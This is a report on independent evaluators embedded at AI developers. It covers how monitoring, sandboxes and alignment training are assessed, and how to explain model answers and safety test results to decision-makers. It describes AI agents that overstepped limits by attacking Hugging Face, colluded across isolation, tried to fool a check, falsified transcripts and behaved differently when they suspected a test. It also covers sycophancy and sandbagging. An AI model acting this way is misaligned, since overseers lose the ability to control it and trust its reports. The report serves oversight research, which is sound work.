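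A flag must then reach someone who can act on it. If monitors cover 95 per cent of harmful runs and flag 80 per cent of those, and a reviewer sees 90 per cent of the flags in time, the developer stops only about 68 per cent of harmful runs (0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90). Evaluators therefore need to test the whole process. Anthropic has acknowledged that it has not extensively evaluated the later stages, in which software summarises flagged activity and people review it. METR's published account of the March exercise doesn't mention testing these stages.

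**Limits on agents** matter when monitoring fails. An evaluator compares what an agent's tasks require with the files, websites, computing power and credentials it can use. She then tests, in a controlled setting, whether the agent can gain more access and whether anyone notices. A good result is that an agent that goes wrong while nobody is watching still can't reach the model weights or the open internet, and that a named person approves every increase in its permissions. A bad result would be an agent that has broad credentials because narrowing them was inconvenient.

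Some findings are hard to judge without more context. For example, Anthropic reports that only some of its internal agents run in sandboxes, which is reasonable if the others do low-risk work but worrying if they can alter training code. Charnock and colleagues knew of no embedded assessment devoted to controls such as sandboxes, although the exercise at OpenAI touched on them. None of OpenAI's four new assessors has them as its main subject either. This omission is strange after a summer when sandbox failures contributed to incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Developers do have a reason to limit what they disclose, because a full description of their controls would be very useful to an attacker.

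**Alignment through training** is the hardest of the three to judge. Training can reward bad behaviour by accident. Anthropic found that a configuration error had made rewards depend partly on the model's private reasoning in 8 per cent of training episodes, which could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to a grader. Behaviour can also change between checkpoints. During one stage of OpenAI's o3 training, the share of cases in which the model wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2 per cent to over 20 per cent. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, its good scores are weak evidence of how it will behave in real use.

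Ideally, deception and cheating stay rare at every checkpoint under tests the evaluator designed. If they rise and then fall, she should be able to trace the fall to a change that removed the incentive. A sudden, unexplained disappearance is a bad sign, because the model may still be misbehaving without writing about it.

The developer's own tests aren't conclusive, because they can miss severe misalignment. Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect it in a reward-seeking model the company called "Hacker-Opus", even though the model had a strong tendency to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Charnock and colleagues also suggest asking technical staff whether they expect current methods to remain reliable in three, six and twelve months. The answers would only be forecasts, but it would be important to know if the engineers were much less confident than the company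 was in its public statements.

### The Hugging Face investigation

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest public account of an examination from inside. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research carried out the investigation at OpenAI's offices. They agreed on seven questions with the company: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed. The agreed scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went, and how the behaviour had arisen in training.

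The original plan allowed two days, from the evening of 29 July. The team started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and 150,000 entries from an improvised message board the agents had used. OpenAI added some 200 transcripts when the team asked for more, but the full set of 1.2 million entries arrived only late on the final day. The team wrote in its first draft that it could not draw confident conclusions.

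OpenAI invited the team back on 5 and 6 August, and they used part of the visit to measure how much was missing from the transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Of the 15 messages about the attack, they could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. It then supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search whose terms the team knew. On the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, the team traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that had produced them and linked nearly all the rest to an agent in the new set.

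This check is probably the most reusable part of the investigation. Without it, three capable investigators might have published a confident account based on less than a third of the relevant activity. The extra visits also corrected simpler mistakes. Until the third visit, the investigators thought a recurring word on the board meant a project stage, when it was an agent's name.

By the end they had reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of an internal research model, and nearly all the others were GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they looked for ways to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face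 mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, although they recognised this was outside their task. They spent much of their effort trying to fool a check that, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never switched on.

These findings have three weaknesses. The records contained only slightly over 90 per cent of the agents' message-board activity. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The team found only obvious experiments and couldn't rule out subtler ones.

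The team also had no access to the research model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it ruled out the most informative experiments. According to The Decoder, METR thinks anyone conducting a thorough investigation should be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations and search the training data for earlier examples. The team investigating at OpenAI could therefore describe the agents' stated reasons in detail, but could not explain how training had produced a model that acted on them.

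The last weakness was that the team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to analyse the material, using about $400,000 of free API credits from OpenAI. The agents produced well over a thousand pages. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Their summaries often adopted the viewpoint of the agent under study and understated its deception. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators said they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

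A model from another company could have reread a sample, though OpenAI would hardly want to send secret transcripts to a competitor. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's machines might have been acceptable. The investigators thought people with enough time would have made fewer errors, but three people could not have read the material in six days.

The investigators' account of the sequence of events is fairly reliable, because they could check it against both the message board and the transcripts. Their accounts of individual agents' motives are less reliable, because they often depended on excerpts chosen by an AI.

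### Duration, timing and team size

A fixed period is the easiest to arrange, because both sides know how many desks, escorts and hours they need. But evaluators rarely know how long a question will take to answer until they have seen the systems. The Hugging Face team got its four extra days because OpenAI chose to offer them. A flexible assessment avoids this by ending when the evaluators have completed agreed tests or reached an agreed level of confidence, usually within a set time limit. The parties can still disagree about whether the evidence is sufficient, and a developer can't plan its staffing as easily.

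Charnock and colleagues think that continuous assessment is already justified at AI developers. Evaluators who stay can follow changes, retest fixes and start investigating an incident without negotiating access again. This argument is convincing for monitoring and permissions, which a developer may change every week. It is less convincing for a narrow question that specialists might settle in six weeks, such as whether a particular set of alignment tests is any good. Continuous work also occupies evaluators who are in short supply, and they can become too close to the developer.

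If the developer chooses the date of a shorter visit, it may invite evaluators when it expects favourable results. A regular timetable removes that choice but gives staff time to tidy up beforehand. Visits can also be triggered by events, such as a jump in capability or a failed safeguard. This focuses effort where the risk has changed, but evaluators usually depend on the developer to tell them that the event has happened.

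Nuclear safeguards, drug manufacturing and British food hygiene all use unannounced inspections. Charnock and colleagues see the appeal for AI but note that vetting, devices and supervision are hard to arrange for an inspector who arrives unannounced. How much surprise adds depends on what is being inspected. With a week's notice, a team can clear a backlog of unread flags or withdraw an embarrassing permission, but it can't easily change what a model has already learned. Resident evaluators can get most of the benefit of surprise with little effort, because they are already in the building and can plant a harmless test alert on a Sunday night.

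The teams so far have been small, with one to three people for each finished exercise and six each for Apollo at OpenAI and METR at Anthropic. Other industries also use small resident teams, such as the two or more inspectors the American nuclear regulator stations at each power plant. But nuclear plants change slowly and their inspectors work from detailed rules, whereas an AI evaluator may have to invent a test for a month-old system.

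Charnock and colleagues divide their three subjects into eight parts, such as the coverage of monitors and the incentives in training. Two people spent three weeks on the monitoring exercise at OpenAI, or six person-weeks. If each part needed the same, a team of six would take eight weeks (48 person-weeks) to complete one pass, leaving five weeks of a 13-week quarter for retests, incidents and writing. This rough estimate is optimistic, because METR's three person-weeks at Anthropic covered only some of the monitoring questions, and the alignment work needs far more computing and rarer skills. One or two people can examine a single system well. Six might keep up with the three subjects at a large developer if they choose the riskiest parts and publish a list of what they left out, but a serious incident would immediately use up their spare weeks.

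## Explaining a model's answers to a decision-maker

Embedded staff also have to judge single answers, usually in far less time than they get for a whole system. Suppose a credit manager at a bank uses a model to read a company's accounts and rate the risk of a £4 million loan. The model gives a rating of "moderate risk, 90 per cent confident" and a page of reasons. She has to decide today and hasn't read the accounts. An embedded assessor who explains the answer to her can find out how much weight it deserves, but he can't tell her whether the rating is right, because nobody will know until the company repays or defaults.

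### Checks before passing an answer on

The interpreter looks up each passage the model cites and checks that it exists, concerns this company and supports what the model wrote. The last check takes the longest and is the easiest to skip. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) warns that working links to relevant pages can hide factual errors and give readers false confidence.

The reliability of citations varies by system and by test. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) collects results from two sets of 100 research tasks. In DRBench (2025), citation accuracy ranged from 78 per cent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 per cent for Claude with search. Even at 94 per cent, a report with 50 citations would have about three that don't support the text. In DRACO (2026), which uses tasks from the search service Perplexity, the best system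 scored 65 per cent for citation quality. The two tests measure different things, so their scores can't be compared directly.

Models also still invent things. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) examined about 40,000 answers from each of five models and found that 3.6 to 5.0 per cent of the software packages they mentioned did not exist. The best of the five did about as well as the best model of 2024. None was a current flagship, so the newest models may do better. An interpreter who has an hour to check an answer should start with the figures that would change the decision, such as the borrower's debt and cash flow.

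**Rewording and repetition.** He then repeats and rewords the question, starting a new conversation each time. "How risky is this loan?" and "How safe is this loan?" should produce the same risk rating. If the model answers "moderate" eight times and "high" twice, the manager should hear about both. Asking again in the same conversation is a poorer test, because the earlier exchange can affect the answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that one small, older model's stated confidence shifted mainly with the length of the conversation, not with the evidence. Ten identical answers are much weaker support than ten analysts who agree, because every run has the same training and blind spots.

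Changing one fact can be more revealing. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it carried on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to carry on. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so the men died both times. Nobody could have learned this from the first answer alone. The interpreter could similarly change the borrower's industry or home town to see whether the rating moves when it shouldn't.

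**Stated confidence.** A model is well calibrated if about 90 per cent of the answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence are right. Some current models are poorly calibrated. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence was about 98 per cent, but it was right about 82 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the ordinary version of the test and mildly overconfident when the researchers buried the evidence.

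An interpreter has no standard correction to apply to a model's confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. The best calibrated, Claude Opus 4.6, tended to be underconfident. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six frontier models to judge the age of an answer's author, and for five of them confidence was a useless or misleading guide to correctness. That task is unusual, so the result may not carry over to loans.

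A bank can use its own records to better judge the model's stated confidence. If the model claimed 90 per cent confidence on 60 earlier loans and experienced analysts later agreed with 45 of the ratings, the interpreter can report 75 per cent agreement, with a plausible range of roughly 63 to 84 per cent. Agreement with analysts doesn't prove the ratings were right, but the bank can measure it years before it knows which loans defaulted. Without such a record, the interpreter should probably leave the model's percentage out of the briefing, because a precise number is hard to ignore once read.

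**Agreement with the user.** Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had one model play a mistaken user who argued with the tested model for up to 25 turns and never gave in. They counted a collapse when the tested model asserted the user's false claim as its own view. The table gives the results for 100 questions that contained a false assumption.

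| Model | Collapsed within 5 turns | Collapsed within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% |

These figures include a few questions (2 to 8 per cent) on which the model didn't give the correct answer even at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the replies, including its own, though a human checker agreed with 88 of 100 sampled verdicts. Few managers would argue with a computer for 25 turns, but five turns is an ordinary conversation, and by then three of the four models had given way on more than 40 per cent of the questions.

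Developers' own sycophancy scores may not measure how a model responds to pressure. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's audit gave Claude Opus 5.5 an average of 1.60 for sycophancy on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, against 1.77 for Opus 5. The audit looks for unprompted excesses of praise, agreement or apology, so a good score doesn't show that the model would resist a determined credit manager. The interpreter therefore needs to read the whole conversation. If the manager wrote "I'm inclined to approve this, do you agree?", the interpreter should ask the model again without revealing her view.

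A model's written reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites two studies. In a 2025 experiment, reasoning models that had used a hint disclosed it in only 1 to 20 per cent of cases. In a 2026 test, 12 models with published weights had faithfulness scores ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent.

Mayne and colleagues are more optimistic. They asked 18 models yes-or-no questions about short profiles, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and collected each answer with its explanation. Five other models then predicted what the first model would say about a slightly different profile, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

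gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors were right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 78 per cent with it, the gain would be 0.08 ÷ 0.30, or about 27 per cent. The actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, so the explanations contained information about how the models decide. However, 5 to 15 per cent of explanations misled all five predictors. In the car dilemma, GPT-5.2's explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures, but its answer no longer followed that principle when the sexes changed.

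Reasoning is most useful to an interpreter when it conflicts with the answer. In one of the *SPINE* conversations, DeepSeek V4 Pro finally agreed that traffic lights detect cars by weight, although its written reasoning had identified agreement as a lie. Across the models whose reasoning Tang and colleagues could read, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50 to 89 per cent of the collapses they analysed. Such a conflict is a good reason to reject an answer, but sensible-looking reasoning is only weak evidence in its favour. Customers also can't simply look up how faithful a model's reasoning is. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, and that Anthropic and OpenAI test faithfulness in different ways.

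Unlike the credit manager, a military commander with four minutes to decide can't wait an hour for these checks, so the interpreter has to run them beforehand on similar questions and tell the commander which kinds of answer to distrust.

### Screening 10,000 documents

Decision-makers also receive answers in bulk, with a single figure for how good the answers are. Suppose a government agency uses a model to search 10,000 contract files for signs of bid-rigging, and 200 of them (2 per cent) contain some. The model flags 90 per cent of those 200 files and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 9,800.

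| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The model classified 9,490 files correctly (180 + 9,310), so its supplier can truthfully call it 95 per cent accurate. But only 180 of the 670 flagged files, or 27 per cent, are relevant. The head of the agency will probably take the supplier's figure to mean that a flagged file is 95 per cent likely to be relevant. If she suspends payment on every flagged contract, nearly three-quarters of the suspensions will be mistakes.

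Accuracy is a poor measure here because irrelevant files are so common. A program that flagged nothing would be 98 per cent accurate and would miss every relevant file. The usefulness of a flag also depends on how common relevant files are. In a batch where 20 per cent of files were relevant, the same model would flag 1,800 relevant files and 400 irrelevant ones, so 82 per cent of its flags would be right. An interpreter who uses a figure from last year's investigation therefore has to check whether relevant files were equally common then.

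He could give the head of the agency two sentences:

> The model flagged 670 of the 10,000 contracts, but we expect only about 180 of those (roughly one in four) to be relevant, so someone should read each flagged contract before we act on it. The model probably also missed about 20 relevant contracts among the 9,330 it did not flag, so we cannot treat those 9,330 as clear.

The model is still useful even though it misses some files. At three minutes a file, reading the flagged ones takes about 34 hours, compared with 500 hours for the whole collection. Whether 20 missed files are acceptable depends on what the agency will do next, which is for its head to decide.

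The number of missed files is the hardest figure to establish. If the interpreter reads 500 randomly chosen unflagged files, he will find about one relevant file on average, and none about a third of the time. He would do better to run the model on files that investigators have already classified. If it catches 180 of 200 known relevant files, its true catch rate is probably between 85 and 93 per cent, so it would miss about 13 to 30 relevant files in a collection like this one.

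### How experts respond to AI advice

A careful briefing does little good if its reader follows the model anyway. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that this bias produces errors of commission, when people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, when they overlook a problem that the tool didn't flag. The head of the agency would make the first kind of error by suspending payments on every flagged contract, and the second by clearing all the others.

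Many of the controlled experiments with language models involve doctors. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases using their usual references, with or without GPT-4. Median scores were 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet GPT-4 on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

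Newer results are more favourable. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave its opinion first or second. However, doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

To measure the effect of a model's mistakes, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, gave 44 doctors six invented cases and the option of consulting ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. They randomly assigned the doctors to see either suggestions without errors or suggestions into which the researchers had inserted serious clinical mistakes. About 70 per cent of the doctors consulted the model, and those exposed to the mistakes scored significantly lower, according to NEJM Clinician. All of them had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, so such training doesn't fully protect doctors from a model's mistakes. The trial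 was small, and it compared bad advice with good advice instead of no advice, so some of the gap may reflect the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice.

Warnings about the reliability of a model's advice seem to help decision-makers. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint, 72 doctors trained in AI worked on six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each piece of advice. These ratings came from three other language models. Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

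The interval is wide enough to include both a trivial benefit and a large one. The researchers tested the general figure and the specific ratings together, so the trial can't show which worked. I think it was probably the specific ratings, because a general accuracy figure can't help a doctor tell the three bad answers from the three good ones. Errors in half the cases may also have kept the doctors more alert than they would be on a ward where the model is nearly always right.

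Explanations don't reliably reduce over-reliance on a model. *Trusting the Tool* cites experiments in which they increased it and others in which they reduced it. The reduction appeared when people could check an answer much more easily than they could work it out themselves. A page number beside the borrower's cash-flow figure makes checking easy, whereas three fluent paragraphs on why the loan is moderately risky may only make the rating more persuasive. The effort needed to correct an answer also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra work or when they viewed AI more favourably.

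Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI advice. In an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from about 80 to 20 per cent. Among very experienced readers it fell from 82 to 46 per cent. The researchers made up the suggestions without using a language model, so the drop may be a different size with one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, also found that more experienced staff relied less on AI, but notes that they may ignore good advice as well.

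Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a chatbot helped prepare patients' visits to specialists. The researchers checked whether doctors had simply adopted the chatbot's assessments, but they could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had its help from those of doctors who didn't. This is a good reason not to assume that every doctor copies the chatbot. However, the researchers planted no errors in this comparison, so it doesn't measure how often doctors would have caught one.

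### Another person to defer to

An interpreter could protect a decision-maker from a bad answer, or could become the new authority she doesn't question. No published trial appears to settle this, and the medical trials tested doctors who used the model themselves. A suitable trial would randomly assign managers to receive a model's answer alone, the answer with an automatic warning, or the answer with a briefing from an embedded interpreter, and some of the answers would contain known errors.

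The closest evidence is a study of the Dutch police, *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*. A researcher spent 31 months, ending in April 2019, observing how the police used a system that predicted where and when crimes such as burglary would happen. Intelligence officers' job was to explain its predictions to police managers.

At first the officers passed on everything, and the managers ignored the long lists. The officers then tried to find out why the system made particular predictions, but the data scientists who had built it couldn't give them a usable answer. The officers had more success learning what the managers wanted. They cut the predicted time slots from an average of 28 to five and the locations from 56 to two, dropped predictions that made no sense to them, and added details such as weak locks or a known burglar nearby.

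Eventually the officers largely replaced the predictions with their own analysis of police records. They presented their advice on a single slide that did not name its source, and the managers usually followed it, unaware of the switch. When burglaries at the station fell by 47 per cent in a year, the managers gave much of the credit to the algorithm, although the fall could have had other causes.

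The officers may well have given better advice than the system did. They knew the neighbourhoods, and they had noticed that the system was predicting car break-ins where cars weren't allowed. But nobody measured whether their advice was more accurate, and the managers could hardly ask for a test when they thought they were already following the algorithm. The study covers one intelligence department and a much simpler kind of model, but a busy executive who wants one slide and a recommendation could easily lead an interpreter of a frontier model to substitute their own advice for the model's.

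The remedy is to keep the model's answer separate from the interpreter's opinion. For the £4 million loan, he might write:

> The model rated this loan moderate in eight runs and high in two. It misread the cash flow of £1.2 million as £2.1 million (accounts, page 41). I think the risk is high.

The manager can check page 41 in a minute, and she can reject his view without rejecting the correction. She should also write down her own rating before she reads either. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less on AI when they have to decide before they see its recommendation. Deciding first should also help with a human adviser, though it takes longer and she has to look at the accounts.

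The bank should keep a record of the interpreter's judgements as well as the model's. Suppose 10 of the model's next 100 ratings are wrong, and he rejects six of them but also rejects nine good ones. A manager who always follows him will make 13 mistakes (the four bad ratings he missed and the nine good ones he rejected), compared with 10 if she always follows the model. He could still be worth his salary if approving a bad loan costs ten times as much as refusing a good one, but the bank can only find that out if it records both kinds of mistake.

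## Explaining safety test results to a decision-maker

A chief executive deciding whether to release a model, pause its training or let more staff use it needs evidence about the model as a whole. She usually gets test scores, counts of monitoring flags and employee surveys, each of which measures something narrower. Embedded staff have to explain how far each one supports the decision.

### From a test score to a claim

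Suppose a developer's policy requires stricter security for any model that can complete at least half of the 40 tasks in a hacking test. Testers give a new model one attempt at each task, and it completes 14 (35 per cent). The product team wants to report that the model is below the threshold.

An evaluator starts by explaining what the test covered. If all 40 tasks involve attacking websites, the score is a poor guide to how well the model can attack a company's internal network. Forty tasks is also a small sample, so a model that completes 14 of them could plausibly have a true success rate from 22 to 50 per cent on tasks of this kind.

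She then asks how hard the testers tried. With five attempts at each task, the same model might complete 22 of the 40 (55 per cent), and a real attacker would have no reason to stop after one attempt. Better tools, longer time limits and extra training could raise the score further. Careful companies make the mistake of testing too lightly too, as Anthropic did when it left repeated sampling out of some early tests. The briefing should mention whether the score was still rising when the testers stopped. If it was, they have found only a lower limit on what the model can do.

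The model may also have recognised the test. Suppose testers find sabotage in 20 of 1,000 trial runs (2 per cent). In 400 of the runs, the model wrote that it might be in a test, and it committed sabotage in two of those (0.5 per cent), compared with 18 of the other 600 (3 per cent). If few real sessions look like tests, 3 per cent is the better guide to ordinary use. It could still be too low, since a model can suspect a test without writing that it does. On a test of skill, a model that recognises the test might do badly on purpose.

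Test results can make a model look better or worse than it is in real use. In 2025, METR ran an agent on a small set of real software tasks. The agent's code often passed all the automated test cases but very rarely passed a manual review, so the automated score made the agent look more useful than it was. OpenAI found that its agents were far less prone to attack infrastructure in the ChatGPT set-up, which suggests that a test without the product's safeguards can overstate the danger. An evaluator who knows the likely direction of the error should tell the decision-maker, because a general warning that results may not carry over doesn't help anyone decide.

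Finally, she compares the result with the threshold that matters for this decision, which may not be the one in the headline. METR measures the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that this older model managed tasks of about 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. A manager who wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs it to succeed nearly every time, so even the 27-minute figure overstates the length of task it can be trusted with. Someone worried about misuse should look at the longer figure, because an attacker can often tolerate failing half the time.

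For the hacking test, the evaluator might write that the model is probably below the threshold with one attempt per task and more likely than not above it with five. Someone then has to decide how many attempts the policy meant. It would have been much better to settle that before anyone saw the score.

### How much monitoring catches

Managers often receive monitoring statistics separately, and each can seem high. In the earlier example, monitors cover 95 per cent of agents' activity and flag 80 per cent of the harmful acts within it. If staff review only 70 per cent of flags in time, instead of 90, the developer catches about 53 per cent of harmful acts in time (0.95 × 0.80 × 0.70).

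| What happens to 1,000 harmful acts | Number |
|---|---|
| No monitor sees the act | 50 |
| A monitor sees it but doesn't flag it | 190 |
| A monitor flags it but staff review the flag too late | 228 |
| Staff catch it in time | 532 |

The multiplication assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that harmful acts are as likely to be monitored as any other activity, and that staff are as likely to promptly review flags raised by harmful acts as any other flags. Both assumptions could easily be wrong. If 30 per cent of harmful acts happen in the unmonitored 5 per cent of activity, perhaps because agents there have unusual permissions, the developer catches only 39 per cent of harmful acts in time. If reviewers can recognise the serious flags and read 95 per cent of those promptly, it catches 72 per cent. The evaluator should give the manager this range along with the 53 per cent.

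The calculation also helps the manager decide what to fix. Extending the monitors to all activity would raise the share to only 56 per cent, and improving the flag rate to 90 per cent would raise it to 60 per cent. Reviewing 90 per cent of flags in time would raise it to 68 per cent, so the developer should probably spend its money on reviewers.

These rates can all change. If the company doubles its use of agents without hiring more reviewers, flags will roughly double and staff will review about 35 per cent of them in time. The developer would then catch 27 per cent of harmful acts, and there would probably be about twice as many such acts. A manager who approved wider use because of the 53 per cent figure would be making a serious mistake.

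Replacing the agent's model can have a similar effect. METR's February 2026 progress report describes an experiment in which detection accuracy depended on how strong the monitor's model was relative to the agent's. If a stronger agent reduced the flag rate from 80 to 60 per cent, the developer would catch 40 per cent of harmful acts in time, even with no change to the monitor or its staffing. The evaluator therefore needs to state when each rate was measured and which model it applies to.

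### When a search finds nothing

Suppose staff run 100,000 sessions a month, and evaluators read 300 of them at random and find no harmful act. As with the hospital's AI scribe, the 95 per cent upper limit on the share of sessions containing a harmful act is about 1 per cent, or 1,000 sessions a month. When evaluators find no harmful act, they can estimate this limit by dividing 3 by the number of sessions they read.

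A manager may mistake the limit of 1,000 for an estimate. It is the highest number that fits reasonably well with the sample, and the real number may be zero. To lower the limit to 10 in 100,000, the evaluators would have to read about 30,000 sessions.

Evaluators can often get a tighter limit by choosing which sessions to sample. Suppose only 2,000 of the 100,000 sessions give the agent permission to change live systems, and the manager is mainly worried about damage to those systems. If a random sample of 300 from these 2,000 again contained no harmful act, the upper limit would be about 20 harmful sessions among the 2,000. The evaluators would learn nothing about the other 98,000 sessions, but that hardly matters for this decision if agents in those sessions really can't reach live systems.

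The sessions also need to be independent. If all 300 come from ten teams, and a faulty configuration affects either all of a team's sessions or none, the evaluators have only ten independent observations. As many as 26 per cent of teams could have the fault, because at that rate a sample of ten would miss it about 5 per cent of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

Monitoring can provide stronger evidence about rare acts because it covers nearly all activity. At the rates in the earlier example, staff who eventually read every flag would see 76 per cent of harmful acts (0.95 × 0.80), even if they saw many of them too late. They would miss all of three separate harmful acts only about 1 per cent of the time (0.24³), so a month with no confirmed flags would be good evidence that there had been fewer than three. But developers usually estimate a flag rate by planting examples, and a monitor may do much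 worse on kinds of harm that nobody thought to plant.

### METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, used both test scores and staff surveys. METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from using AI in research, and whether anything was likely to stop it. Faster progress matters for safety because it leaves less time to build safeguards before the next increase in capability.

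METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They did the work of about two and a half full-time employees and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work began before Amodei's September pledge, and Anthropic treats the two as separate.

Zvi reproduces METR's list of the data it saw, which included:

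- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks;
- historical figures on training compute and on how efficiently Anthropic trains and runs its models;
- headcount, and Anthropic's attribution of progress to particular staff;
- surveys of how much staff thought AI helped them;
- the volume of code that staff produced, and spending on AI agents;
- internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously.

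Two Anthropic researchers with deep knowledge of the subject met METR's team often, collected data and commented on the analysis. Anthropic refused a small number of requests. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it had to rely on Anthropic's records of what they could do.

Most of the METR team concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They based this judgement on all the evidence, including material that Anthropic redacted from the public version, and some of the team disagreed with it.

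The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR found that Anthropic's scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's plainer statement that Anthropic seemed to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

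| Estimate of the speed-up | What it is based on |
|---|---|
| 1.9 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) | METR's main analysis of AECI scores |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | The same scores under other reasonable analysis choices |
| 1.4 | An analysis that includes models from all developers |
| About 2 (1.3 to 3 would not surprise METR) | The judgement of most of the team, from all the evidence |

The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is narrower than METR's real uncertainty. As Brinsa points out, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from choices such as which models to include. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A decision-maker who saw only the interval would wrongly think METR had ruled out a small acceleration.

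METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. The public evidence doesn't seem to be enough to choose between them.

*Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) explains that METR's figure was higher than the acceleration of 1.7 in Claude Haiku 5.5's system card (its published technical document) because METR included newer internal models. Three of these had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. Including them made a lasting change of pace look more likely than a single jump. An outside reviewer who used only released models would have had weaker grounds for choosing between those two interpretations.

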